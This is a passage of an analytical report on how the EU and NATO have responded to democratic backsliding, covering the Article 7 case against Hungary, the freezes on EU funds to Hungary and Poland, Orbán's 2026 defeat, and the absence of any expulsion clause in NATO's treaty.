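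Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed Hungary for eight years when the European Parliament opened a case against the country on 12 September 2018, based on a report by the Dutch Green member Judith Sargentini. The vote was 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions. Hungary challenged the count in court, because the proposal had 69 per cent of the votes if abstentions were excluded, above the required two-thirds, but under 65 per cent if they were included. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that abstentions do not count as votes cast.

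The Council held its first hearing a year after the Parliament's vote. The *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (Hungarian Helsinki Committee and other Hungarian civil-society groups, 2026) states that ministers heard Hungary's representatives many times but never addressed a recommendation to the country. In April 2025 a Council representative told the Parliament that the Council "remains seized of the matter" (European Parliament, 2025).

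In November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 415 to 193 for a resolution, *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*, that called the country an electoral autocracy. Members said that inaction by the Commission and the Council had contributed to this, and asked them to move to the finding of a breach, a step the Parliament cannot propose itself. The case was still open when Hungarian voters removed Orbán in the April 2026 election.

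### Why did ministers never vote on a warning?

The unanimity rule, the usual explanation for the failure of Article 7, applies only to the finding of a breach. A warning needed 21 governments of 26, so Poland, Slovakia and two or three others could not have blocked it. The hearings took place behind closed doors and nobody published a count, so it is impossible to say whether 21 governments were ever willing to issue a warning.

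Governments probably had several reasons not to call a vote. A failed vote would have cleared the accused government, which made it risky to call one without a safe majority. A successful vote would have led to demands for a finding of a breach, which governments expected someone to veto. Some were also wary of setting a precedent that others could use against them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Article 7(1) TEU mechanism (preventive arm)* (2020) reports the criticism that Article 7 leaves the decision to partisan actors instead of impartial institutions. National ministers judge a colleague with whom they must soon negotiate fishing quotas or the budget.

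Hungary could also retaliate. EU decisions on foreign policy, tax and the long-term budget require unanimity, which gave Hungary considerable leverage despite its small economy and population of fewer than ten million. In its 2025 resolution the Parliament condemned Hungary's vetoes on aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia, and regretted that Hungary had used the veto to extract concessions on the rule of law. Suspending Hungary's vote would have removed that leverage, but the other members would have faced its vetoes until they agreed on the suspension.

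### Kelemen's authoritarian equilibrium

In *The European Union's authoritarian equilibrium* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Kelemen argues that EU membership leaves backsliding governments unpunished and also helps them survive. Party allies protect them from intervention, EU money supports their rule, and the right to live anywhere in the Union encourages discontented citizens to leave.

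The argument about parties rests on a comparison between the EU and democratic federations, which Kelemen had developed in *Europe's Other Democratic Deficit* (2017). Democratic federations have often contained undemocratic states or provinces. In the United States, the national Democratic Party tolerated one-party white rule in the South for decades because Southern votes gave it seats in Congress. Its leaders turned against the Southern regimes once the association lost them support elsewhere. European parties have the same reason to protect a useful autocrat, but few German voters know which Hungarian party sits with the Christian Democrats in the European Parliament, so the Christian Democrats lose little support at home. Kelemen thinks that party politics in the EU is developed enough for parties to gain from protecting an autocrat, but not enough for voters to punish them for it.

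EU transfers amounted to several per cent of Hungary's economic output in some years of the 2010s. National governments decide who receives most of the money, and in Hungary many contracts went to businessmen close to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, among them Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend from his home village. The transfers help a government build roads, reward supporters and keep taxes lower than it otherwise could. By the definitions used here, partners that pay for this are enabling the government, even if they criticise it.

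Emigration removes a government's opponents from the country. A young doctor in Budapest who dislikes the government can move to Vienna without a visa, and once she leaves she no longer marches, joins a party or persuades her neighbours. The money she sends home also supports the economy. Hungarian voting rules weakened the opposition further. Ethnic Hungarians in Romania or Serbia with no address in Hungary could vote by post, and more than nine in ten of those votes went to Fidesz, while emigrants who kept a Hungarian address had to vote in person at an embassy or consulate.

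Two of Kelemen's three mechanisms, party and money, are extensively documented. The political effect of the third, emigration, is harder to show because nobody can observe how the emigrants would have voted and organised had they stayed. Emigration also causes labour shortages that make a government unpopular.

Both governments eventually lost elections. PiS, which never had the EPP's protection, governed for eight years. Orbán had that protection for more than a decade and governed for sixteen years. By the time he lost, Fidesz had left the EPP and the EU had frozen part of Hungary's EU funding. Kelemen's account would predict this pattern, since an equilibrium should last until something disturbs it. But one would also expect any government to lose after that long in office when it faced a strong new opponent, so the two defeats do not settle whether he is right.

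### How did the European People's Party protect Fidesz?

The EPP is an alliance of centre-right parties, including Germany's Christian Democrats, and has been the largest group in the Parliament since 1999. Fidesz belonged to it when Orbán returned to power in 2010. In July 2013, the Parliament voted 370 to 249 to adopt a report criticising Hungary's new constitution. Most of the EPP opposed the report. The EPP's president, Joseph Daul, spoke at a Fidesz rally in Budapest before Hungary's 2014 election.

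The timing of the Commission's action is the strongest evidence that this protection mattered. The Commission opened its formal dialogue with Poland within three months of the PiS government taking office. It never opened one with Hungary, although by then Fidesz had been dismantling checks on its power for more than five years and the Parliament had asked the Commission to act. PiS sat with a smaller group of conservatives and nationalists and had no allies as influential in Brussels.

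Another explanation for the difference is that Fidesz had a two-thirds majority and could rewrite the constitution, so most of what it did was legal in Hungary. PiS lacked such a majority and openly defied Poland's constitutional court, so the Commission had a simpler case against it. Both explanations are probably true, but we cannot tell from the Hungarian record alone how much each contributed.

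Fidesz offered its allies votes in the European Parliament. In July 2019 the Parliament elected Ursula von der Leyen president of the Commission with 383 votes, nine more than she needed. Orbán's government backed her, and his alliance had 13 members in the Parliament. The ballot was secret, but she may well have owed her office to them. The Commission is one of the bodies that can propose finding a breach under Article 7.

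The EPP's protection of Fidesz weakened gradually. In September 2018 more EPP members voted for opening the Article 7 case than against it, and the motion would have failed without their votes. The EPP suspended Fidesz in March 2019, after Fidesz put up posters attacking Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president and a member of the EPP. Fidesz's members stayed in the EPP's parliamentary group and kept voting with it. On 3 March 2021 the group changed its rules so that it could suspend a whole national delegation, and Orbán withdrew his members the same day.

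This sequence supports the view that party allies enable backsliding. They gave Fidesz political cover while it rebuilt the courts, the media and the electoral system. But the Council held no vote on Hungary in the five years after Fidesz left the European People's Party, so party protection explains the delay better than the lack of a sanction.

### Why Austria and not Italy?

EU governments have acted together against a fellow member's government once, outside Article 7. In Austria's October 1999 election, the far-right Freedom Party won 27 per cent of the vote. Its leader, Jörg Haider, had praised the Third Reich's employment policy. When the centre-right People's Party prepared to form a coalition with the Freedom Party, the other fourteen members announced that they would cut political contacts with such a government, refuse to support Austrian candidates for posts in international organisations,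 and receive Austrian ambassadors only at a technical level.

The measures that the fourteen other member states took against Austria lasted from February to September 2000. They were bilateral, and Austria kept its EU vote and funding. They also do not quite fit the definition of a sanction used here, because they punished the choice of a coalition partner, and the new government had not yet done anything to Austria's courts or elections.

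The coalition survived. Haider gave up the leadership of his party that spring but remained its dominant figure, and the chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, presented himself as the defender of a small country against foreign bullying. Three experts, among them the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, examined Austria's record for the fourteen other member states. They reported in September that the government respected European values and that the measures had at first encouraged it to do so, but that keeping them would be counterproductive because they had stirred up nationalist feeling. They also recommended a preventive procedure, which the Treaty of Nice added as the Article 7 warning.

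In June 2001 Silvio Berlusconi formed a government in Italy with the Northern League, which campaigned against immigrants, and the National Alliance, whose predecessor was founded by followers of Mussolini. Belgium's foreign minister, Louis Michel, had suggested before the election that the EU might act, but no member imposed any measures on Italy.

Size is the most obvious reason why the other governments isolated Austria but not Italy, though not the only possible one. Italy had about 57 million people to Austria's 8 million, had ten votes in the Council to Austria's four, and was one of the six founding members. But Italy's case also came after Austria's, when the governments had just learned that isolation could strengthen its target. In addition, Italy's National Alliance had formally renounced fascism in 1995, and the Northern League had won only about 4 per cent of the vote. *The Right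 and the Righteous?* (2001), by Michael Merlingen, Cas Mudde and Ulrich Sedelmeier, traces the measures against Austria partly to politicians in France and Belgium who feared the far right at home.

Berlusconi's first government, in 1994, included the same two allies, and Italy's partners responded only with gestures, such as a Belgian minister's refusal to shake an Italian colleague's hand. They tolerated Italy before the Austrian case as well as after it, so Italy's size is a likelier explanation than lessons learned from Austria. Poland and Hungary are evidence against the size explanation. Poland has almost four times Hungary's population, yet the Commission moved against Poland first and much faster.

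Party politics does not explain why EU governments treated Austria and Italy differently. Schüssel's and Berlusconi's parties both belonged to the EPP, and social democrats headed most of the other governments in both years. Italy's size probably protected it to some extent, but the cases are too few and too different to show how much. None of the cases involved a dominant member. Italy was one of four large states in a union of fifteen, and its partners would have lost far less by offending it than most American allies would lose by offending the United States.

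### What is a procedure without a penalty good for?

Defenders of Article 7 argue that it stigmatises a government and creates a record that others can act on. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee adds that it covers matters other EU procedures leave out, from the electoral system to minority rights, and that it lets member states make recommendations before imposing sanctions. Since 2018 the Parliament has produced two more long reports on Hungary, in 2022 and 2025.

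Courts have used such records. In 2018 an Irish judge asked the Court of Justice whether doubts about Polish courts allowed her to refuse to send a suspect, Artur Celmer, to Poland under the EU's system of arrest warrants. The court answered that she should consider both the state of the Polish judiciary and the risk to Celmer, and that the Commission's Article 7 proposal was particularly relevant evidence. The proposal thus had a legal effect without a vote in the Council, though a modest one, since the judge eventually ordered the surrender. Under the law on arrest warrants, the members can suspend the system for a whole country only after the European Council has found a serious and persistent breach.

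The effect of stigma is harder to measure. Orbán's government fought the Article 7 case in court and denounced it for years, which suggests that the stigma mattered to him, but he also used the case at home as proof that foreigners were attacking Hungary. The case did not stop him, and the Parliament said in a resolution that the situation became considerably worse after the case opened.

The procedure has put clearer pressure on Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, who became prime minister in May 2026 and wants it closed. In The Jordan Times' *Hungary seeks Irish help to end EU censure proceedings*, he explains that the Parliament has to withdraw its complaint before the Council can end the case. Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who leads the file, told Genovese that she is working through a checklist of criteria. One is the repeal of a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality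 and gender change, which the government had not promised. Magyar's government wants a good reputation in Brussels, so it has more reason to meet these criteria than Orbán had.

The EPP, which includes Magyar's party Tisza, wants a quick end to the procedure against Hungary. UNN's *Magyar and Metsola discussed the possible cancellation* (2026) reports that EPP leader Manfred Weber called for this in April, the month of the election. In June the Hungarian Helsinki Committee called closure premature, because the new government's promises had not yet become working rules and because it has a two-thirds majority, as Orbán's did, with few institutions left to check it. Party loyalty may shorten scrutiny of a friendly government, much as it once delayed scrutiny of Fidesz. But Magyar's government is at least dismantling part of Orbán's system, so the EPP has a better case for leniency than it had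 with Fidesz before 2021.

Withdrawal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, or 480 if all 719 members vote. Genovese counts 184 in the EPP and almost 200 in the three groups to its right, which have always regarded Article 7 as interference. About a hundred more would have to come from the liberals and the Socialists. A Parliament delegation visited Budapest from 26 to 28 October and found many positive changes and some remaining concerns (Karóczkai, *Az EP-delegáció szerint sok pozitív változás történt Magyarországon, de maradtak még aggályaik*, 2026). In December, the Socialists were demanding further democratic reforms, and the question had become entangled in negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle (Euronews, *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny*, 2026).

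## Did withholding EU money restrain Hungary and Poland?

EU members never agreed on a penalty under Article 7, but between 2021 and 2026 EU institutions held back tens of billions of euros from Hungary and Poland over corruption, courts under political control and the treatment of minorities. Both countries were weaker members that depended on EU money. According to RTÉ's *Why EU funding was the decisive factor in Hungary's election*, Hungary received €27.2 billion from the EU between 2014 and 2020, or about 3.2 per cent of its economic output a year.

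### Four ways to withhold money

The EU used four tools, none of which needs a unanimous vote.

| Tool | What sets it off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionality Regulation (2020) | A breach of the rule of law that threatens the EU budget | The Council, by qualified majority, on a Commission proposal |
| Recovery-fund milestones | A promised reform that the government has not completed | The Commission, under a plan that the Council approves by qualified majority |
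| Conditions on cohesion funds | Failure to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | The Commission |
| Daily fines | Disobeying an order or judgment of the Court of Justice | The Court, usually at the Commission's request |

Under the Conditionality Regulation, in force since January 2021, the EU can withhold money only if the Commission shows that a breach of the rule of law harms the EU budget, or seriously risks harming it, in a sufficiently direct way. The regulation covers rigged public contracts and prosecutors who ignore fraud, but not a government's takeover of broadcasters if it keeps honest accounts. The Commission used the regulation against Hungary but never against Poland, where the main dispute was about judges.

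A qualified majority is 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The accused state keeps its vote, but it can block a decision only if several other governments join it. If Poland, Slovakia and Italy had all sided with Hungary, the four would have represented only about a quarter of the population, and a blocking group needs more than 35 per cent.

To get money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, each government writes a plan of investments and reforms, and the Commission pays in instalments as the government completes agreed steps, called milestones. Hungary had to meet 27 "super milestones" before it could receive any regular payment. Ministers formally approve each plan, but Euronews (2023) described an unwritten agreement that governments do not block one another's plans once the Commission has endorsed them. A government that completes no milestones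 receives no regular payments, whereas under Article 7 a deadlock among ministers protects the accused government.

Cohesion funds are the EU's investment money for poorer regions. According to the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the Commission approved ten Hungarian programmes in 2022 but withheld the payments because of four failings, which concerned the independence of judges, academic freedom, the right to asylum, and a "child protection" law that restricts material about homosexuality.

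Fines are much smaller than the funds the EU has withheld. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day it continued to ignore an earlier ruling on asylum seekers. The daily fine comes to €365 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of Hungary's economic output. Orbán refused to pay and kept the policy, and the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. The bill had grown to more than €800 million by the time he lost office.

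### Why did the first suspension take twelve years?

Orbán returned to power in May 2010, but the Council first suspended money over the rule of law in December 2022. EU finance ministers had acted much faster when Hungary's budget deficit was too large, suspending €495 million of its cohesion money in March 2012. They lifted the suspension three months later, after the government reduced the deficit. Orbán could give way on the deficit without endangering his hold on power. Accepting independent prosecutors would have been riskier, because they might have investigated his friends.

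The EU had no comparable procedure for the rule of law until the Conditionality Regulation, which member governments weakened and delayed. Under the Commission's 2018 draft, a suspension of funds would have taken effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it. The governments changed this so that a suspension needs a qualified majority in favour. In November 2020 Hungary and Poland vetoed the EU's long-term budget and the recovery fund, together worth €1.8 trillion, to try to stop the regulation. They dropped the veto in exchange for a promise that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on its legality.

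The Court upheld the regulation in February 2022. The Commission opened its case against Hungary on 27 April, 24 days after Orbán won his fourth election in a row. The two governments could not veto the regulation itself, but they had used their vetoes over the budget, which requires unanimity, to delay its use, and the delay lasted until after the Hungarian election.

In the Jacques Delors Centre's *Three questions about Viktor Orbán's defeat* (2026), the EU scholar Thu Nguyen concludes that the Union should intervene at the first signs of trouble, because democratic backsliding is very hard to reverse once it is entrenched. Fidesz had finished building its system by 2022, so withholding money could still bring about changes to that system but was too late to prevent it.

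### What did Orbán's government concede?

In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending €7.5 billion in EU funds for Hungary. The Hungarian government promised 17 remedies and set up an Integrity Authority to oversee public contracts. The Commission judged the remedies insufficient and kept its proposal, but the Council cut the suspension to €6.3 billion, 55 per cent of the money in three cohesion programmes. In the same week as the Council's decision, Hungary lifted its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies.

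Hungary's government made a larger concession in May 2023. To unlock cohesion money, it gave more power to the National Judicial Council, which judges elect, and stopped public authorities from challenging final court judgments in the Constitutional Court. Hungarian judges had wanted some of these changes for years, and there is no evidence that Orbán would have made them without the freeze, so this counts as restraint by the definition used here.

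Hungary complied only in part. The government refused to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, and kept its asylum policy and its law on homosexuality. It left politicians' allies on the boards of the foundations that run most universities. RTÉ's article cites academic work that describes Hungary's response in 2022 and 2023 as selective compliance. Orbán accepted reforms that did him little harm and gave up EU money where a reform might have weakened his control.

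### The December 2023 release

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence, which made it eligible for about €10.2 billion of cohesion money. EU leaders were to decide the next day whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to veto. dpa's *European Parliament will sue over EU payments to Hungary* reports that on 12 December Orbán's aide Balázs Orbán (no relation) suggested to Bloomberg that Hungary might lift its veto on aid to Ukraine if the Commission released EU money. At the summit Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders approved the talks. That night he blocked €50 billion in aid to Ukraine, but he accepted it on 1 February 2024.

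On 12 December the Hungarian parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office with powers to investigate organisations and journalists that receive foreign money, which gave the government a new way to harass its critics. The next day the Commission rewarded the government for making Hungary's courts more independent.

The European Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, one of the advocates general who advise the Court, proposed annulling the decision. She found that the Commission had allowed payments before the reforms were in force or being applied, had not properly assessed several of them, and had given no reasons for departing from its own conditions. According to eucrim's *Spotlight AG*, she rejected for lack of evidence the most serious charge, that the Commission had traded money for the lifting of Orbán's veto. As of August 2026, eucrim's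 *Case C-225/24* listed no judgment.

The timing of the release looks like a trade, which the government had publicly offered. But Hungary had adopted a judicial reform, and the Commission had a legal deadline for assessing it. Whatever the motive, the release weakened the pressure on Orbán and gave his government money it needed, so Hungary's partners were again partly enabling him. It also showed Hungary that foreign policy vetoes could be worth billions. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court, but if the judges follow it, the Commission will have to explain future releases condition by condition, which would make such bargains harder.

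### How much did the freeze cost Hungary?

Published totals for the EU money withheld from Hungary differ mainly because they refer to different dates. *Hungary's 2026 Election Signals Democratic Shift*, the Europe Center's summary of a Stanford seminar, gives Daniel Kelemen's figure of €32 billion for 2022. About €21 billion was still withheld after the EU released some funds in December 2023. *Orban's defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, puts the amount in April 2026 at roughly €18 billion, made up of €10.4 billion from the recovery fund and €7.4 billion in cohesion money. By then, Hungary had permanently lost some of the money withheld earlier.

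€18 billion is about €1,900 for every Hungarian. If the EU had paid it out evenly from 2023 to 2026, it would have added spending worth about 2 per cent of Hungary's economic output each year. That is an upper limit, because governments spend EU money slowly. Hungary could also keep using its allocation from the 2014–2020 budget until the end of 2023, and it continued to receive farm subsidies.

The freeze can therefore explain little of the crisis of 2023, when the economy shrank by almost 1 per cent after inflation had peaked above 25 per cent. Energy prices, a weak currency and heavy spending before the 2022 election mattered more, although doubts about EU money may have helped weaken the currency. The freeze is a more plausible cause of the weak growth in the next two years. The economy grew by only 0.4 per cent in 2025, when public investment was low and the government had little money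 for new projects. But German industry, the main customer for Hungarian car parts, was also in a slump.

### Did it help to defeat Orbán?

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won about 55 per cent of the vote and Fidesz about 37. The preliminary count gave Tisza 138 of the 199 seats, five more than it needed to change the constitution (Csaky 2026, *What Orbán’s departure means for Hungary and for Europe*).

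*How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (Kelemen, 2026) argues that pressure from Brussels "played a crucial role". In Kelemen's account, Hungarians had put up with corruption as long as their living standards rose. The suspension of EU funds contributed to an economic slowdown and began to unravel Orbán's patronage network. Voters then noticed that Hungary was falling behind its neighbours while the prime minister's family restored a Habsburg estate. RTÉ's article makes a similar case and adds that many Hungarians wanted to end the quarrel with Brussels to get the money back.

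Other accounts give more weight to the campaign. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, explains that Orbán's large majorities had come from rural districts, some with as few as 30,000 voters. Magyar spent two years touring the countryside, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day, and won 93 of the 106 constituencies. Orbán had designed the electoral system to reward the largest party, assuming the opposition would always be divided. Once Magyar had united it, the bonus seats went to him. Scheppele treats recovering EU money as one of several motives that brought left and right together. At the Stanford seminar, the political scientist Hanna Folsz likewise stressed the economy, corruption scandals and Tisza's campaigning.

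Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, raise the main difficulty for Kelemen's view. They write that stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new, and that the government had successfully blamed Brussels, migrants and others in 2014, 2018 and 2022. In their account, the change was that a former Fidesz insider challenged Orbán and made his defeat seem possible. They also argue that the party's control of the media had left its own leaders unable to see how popular Tisza was. Their claim that these problems were old is convincing for corruption and hospitals but weaker for stagnation, because the Hungarian economy grew quickly in most years from 2013 to 2022, and three years of almost no growth were new to Orbán's voters.

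The order of events suggests that Magyar's campaign did more than the freeze to weaken Fidesz. Fidesz stayed far ahead of a divided opposition throughout 2023, despite the recession and the freeze. Its decline began in February 2024, when President Katalin Novák resigned over her pardon of a man who had helped cover up child abuse, and Magyar broke with the party. Four months later, his Tisza party won 30 per cent in the European Parliament election, against 45 for Fidesz. The freeze had been in place for more than a year, so it cannot by itself explain such a sudden shift in support, although it may have helped Magyar keep the voters he had won.

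He could also use the freeze in a way that earlier challengers could not. His promise to bring the money home was believable because the Commission had published its conditions. Everyone could see that Orbán would not meet them, so re-electing the government in effect meant forgoing €18 billion.

The freeze probably did not decide which party won. Tisza beat Fidesz by 18 percentage points, so the freeze would have changed the winner only if it had caused more than 9 per cent of all voters to switch from Fidesz to Tisza, which is unlikely for one cause among many. But Tisza won its two-thirds majority by only a few seats, so a much smaller effect could have given Magyar the power to undo Orbán's constitutional changes.

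Comparing towns could give better evidence. The Council suspended money in three programmes, and some towns had relied on those programmes more than others. If the freeze cost Fidesz votes, the party should have lost more support in those towns than in similar ones, after allowing for how often Magyar visited. The same comparison could show whether firms close to Fidesz won fewer contracts and whether local mayors then did less for the party. Economists could also estimate how Hungary would have grown without the freeze by comparing it with a weighted mix of neighbouring countries that had the same energy shock and the same exposure to German industry. Surveys of the same people every few months could show whether those who left Fidesz were worried about EU money before they heard of Magyar or learned to care about it from him.

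Until researchers have done this work, the most reasonable reading is that the freeze helped a strong challenger and would probably not have removed Orbán without one. That is a smaller effect than Kelemen claims, but a larger one than Article 7 had.

### Poland: concessions, then an election

Poland's PiS government conceded more than Hungary's. In September 2021 the Commission warned several regions that they could lose EU money because their assemblies had declared themselves free of "LGBT ideology". Four assemblies withdrew their declarations within weeks. PiS dominated all four, and nothing else had changed that month, so this is one of the clearest cases of politicians reversing a decision to keep EU money. However, the declarations had little legal effect, and the assemblies lost little by withdrawing them.

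The dispute over Poland's judges was harder to resolve. PiS had created a Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court that could suspend judges and cut their pay. The Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop the chamber's work and, in October 2021, fined it €1 million a day for disobeying. The Commission also withheld approval of Poland's recovery plan for more than a year, and when it approved the plan in June 2022, it made abolishing the chamber a condition for payment. The Polish parliament abolished the chamber that summer and replaced it with a new one. In November 2022 the new chamber reinstated Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge whom the old one had suspended two years earlier.

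Many of the new chamber's members owed their posts to the same politicised appointment system, so judges' associations called the change cosmetic. In December 2022 the government proposed moving disciplinary cases to a different court. Its small coalition partner, led by the justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, opposed the bill as a surrender to Brussels. The bill passed anyway, but in February 2023 President Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal. The Tribunal's judges were quarrelling over who was their lawful president, and they did not rule on the bill before the election. The Court of Justice halved the fine in April, which suggests it saw some progress, but the recovery money stayed frozen and the fines came to more than half a billion euros.

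PiS came first in the election of 15 October 2023 with 35 per cent of the vote, down from 44 per cent in 2019, but lost its majority. Three opposition groups won 248 of the 460 seats. Donald Tusk, like Magyar later, had promised to unlock the EU money. But inflation had reached 18 per cent that year, a near-total ban on abortion had angered many women, and turnout was the highest since the end of communism. Poland was also still spending its share of the previous EU budget, so voters had felt little of the freeze. If the freeze influenced them, it was through the prospect of money rather than hardship. The opposition had 17 seats more than it needed, so even a modest effect might have mattered.

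The Irish Times' *EU needs to rein in Hungary expectations after Viktor Orbán's election defeat* reports that the Commission unblocked €137 billion for Poland after Tusk agreed an action plan. His government has not fully carried out the plan because it lacks a large majority and shares power with a conservative president. The Commission had used most of its leverage at the start. Csaky calls this a warning against rewarding reform before it leads to results.

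The EU was only slightly stricter with Magyar. About ten of Hungary's 27 milestones were still wholly or partly unmet when he won the election. On 29 May, within weeks of taking office, he agreed with Ursula von der Leyen on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. Euronews (2026) reported that both denied the deal depended on his lifting Hungary's veto over Ukraine. Hungary had to finish its reforms by the end of August, when the recovery fund closed.

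Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026) reports that parliament adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation while working to meet the EU's conditions. In October the Council ended its 2022 suspension of funds and released the remaining €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that by 20 November Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the €10 billion recovery payment.

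The money sped up the reforms, but much of this legislation was already in Magyar's programme, so it is weaker evidence of leverage than it looks. His treatment of asylum seekers will be a better test, because he campaigned on "zero tolerance" for illegal migration. Csaky points out that full access to the funds requires him to obey the Court's ruling on asylum seekers' rights.

### Who paid for the freeze?

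Freezing a government's EU money also hurts people who oppose that government. The Conditionality Regulation tries to prevent this by requiring governments to keep paying the final recipients, such as towns, firms and charities, from their own budgets. According to CEPS, this rule failed in Hungary because the Council suspended the money before the programmes began, so no recipient yet had a legal claim to payment. Orbán's government kept control of the remaining funds, and CEPS cites evidence that it used this control against places that did not support it, above all Budapest. The city's opposition mayor, Gergely Karácsony, complained that cities were being punished for the government's offences.

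Students and researchers lost out as well. In December 2022 the Council barred new EU grants to the universities that Orbán had handed to foundations with politically appointed boards. This shut them out of Erasmus+, which pays for study abroad, and Horizon Europe, which funds research. CEPS considers the ban justified but badly explained, and says it weakened public support for the EU's measures. According to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), the universities may rejoin both programmes in spring 2027, more than four years after the ban.

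Governments can use such costs to turn voters against the partners that impose them. In autumn 2022, with inflation above 20 per cent, Orbán's government used billboards showing a bomb marked "sanctions" to accuse Brussels of ruining the country. The sanctions were on Russia, but the campaign prepared voters to blame the EU for any hardship.

In survey experiments, Bernd Schlipphak and colleagues (*When are governmental blaming strategies effective?*, 2023) found that people's acceptance of EU sanctions against backsliding depends on who assigns the blame and how much they trust that source. Attacks on Brussels should therefore work best on people who already trust their government, which would strengthen its core vote without winning over its critics. That fits what happened to the Hungarian and Polish governments, which kept more than a third of the voters but lost power. But the experiments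 tested reactions to short messages, so they cannot show how people will vote after three years without growth, when a challenger is offering a different explanation.

"Smart conditionality" would redirect the suspended money from the government to cities, universities and civil-society groups. CEPS doubts that this would work if officials tried to shield every deserving recipient from the start. Recipients who lose nothing have no reason to put pressure on their government. It is also hard to tell innocent recipients from complicit ones in a country where mayors and rectors have to stay on good terms with ministers to do their jobs.

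Under the Commission's proposal for the 2028–2034 budget, a government that failed to correct a breach within a year would permanently lose the suspended money, and the EU could spend it elsewhere, including on programmes that support democracy or fight corruption. CEPS prefers a version that allows two or three years where reforms need longer and reserves the money for groups in the same country. This would keep the pressure on the government and weaken the complaint that Brussels is robbing the population. But the long-term budget needs unanimous approval, so any government that expects to be the next target can hold it up, as Hungary and Poland did in 2020.

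### What gave the money its force?

The freeze on EU money worked as well as it did because Hungary and Poland depended on the EU, the other members could outvote them, and both countries still held elections that their governments could lose.

Hungary depended on EU money the most, and Orbán tried to reduce that dependence. He borrowed €1 billion from Chinese state banks in 2024, and in November 2025 he announced that President Trump had promised him a "financial shield". Neither came close to replacing €18 billion in EU money, most of it grants. A richer member would have been less vulnerable. Germany pays far more into the EU budget than it gets back, so a German government that lost its EU funds could withhold its contributions, which would hurt the other members more than Germany.

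Majority voting mattered because no single protector could block the decision. But Orbán regained some of what he had lost whenever the EU needed his consent on something else, as it did in December 2022 and December 2023. Majority voting on money protects the other members from blackmail only if they do not need the target's vote on other matters.

Neither Orbán nor PiS ever agreed to the reforms that would have cost them control, so financial pressure led to a change of government only through elections. Prospect suggests that the EU also helped make this possible, because Orbán could not have banned opposition parties or made elections unlosable while Hungary remained a member. That is a guess about what he would have done outside the Union. It is easier to show that the European Parliament protected Magyar, who was a member from 2024. When Orbán's prosecutors sought to try him over a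 minor offence, the Parliament refused to lift his immunity, so he could not be prosecuted before the election.

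## Why has NATO not penalised Turkey for becoming less democratic?

Turkey's allies have had fewer ways to penalise it than Hungary's EU partners. NATO does not pay its members billions that it could withhold, and it has no equivalent of the EU's Article 7. Turkey joined NATO in 1952, and V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since the mid-2010s. It has the alliance's second-largest armed forces but, like Hungary, is weaker than its partners combined. Individual allies have still penalised Turkey several times, nearly always for what it did abroad, so the lack of a procedure only partly explains why they have tolerated its turn away from democracy.

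### What can the allies do under the treaty?

NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* of 1949 has no article that deals with a member that stops being a democracy. Its preamble commits the parties to safeguarding a civilisation "founded on the principles of democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law", and in Article 2 they promise to strengthen "their free institutions". Under Article 10 they may invite only European states that can further the treaty's principles. Article 13 covers only voluntary withdrawal, which takes effect a year after a country gives notice.

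The North Atlantic Treaty has no clause for suspending or expelling a member. According to Just Security's *Can Turkey be Expelled from NATO?*, Canada proposed in December 1948 that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, should have that power, mainly in case of a communist takeover. The other negotiators did not want to raise the question of how the Council would vote. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators that a clause for throwing countries out would suggest that "you are rather doubtful about them before you start". He expected any communist government to leave by itself. The founders of an AI coalition would face the same awkwardness, and MacAskill's draft treaty also has no clause for suspending or expelling members.

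The allies make every decision by consensus. Their governments consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all, and they never vote (NATO, 2023). The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024) points out that this rule is a custom and that the treaty does not mention it.

American politicians and officials have several times looked for a way around these limits, often during a dispute over a war. In May 2003, after several allies had resisted the invasion of Iraq, the Senate asked the Bush administration to raise the possibility of changing the consensus rule and of suspending a member. Just Security reports that in 2019 Senator Lindsey Graham promised to call for Turkey's suspension if it attacked the Kurdish forces in Syria that had helped the United States against Islamic State, and Representative Eliot Engel suggested that Washington consider expelling it. In April 2026 the Pentagon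 reportedly considered suspending Spain, which had refused to let American forces use its bases and airspace against Iran. The Kyiv Independent's *Trump cannot expel NATO members over Iran stance, alliance official says* reports that a NATO official replied that the treaty does not provide for suspension or expulsion. A German government spokesperson said that Spain's membership was not in question, according to DW.

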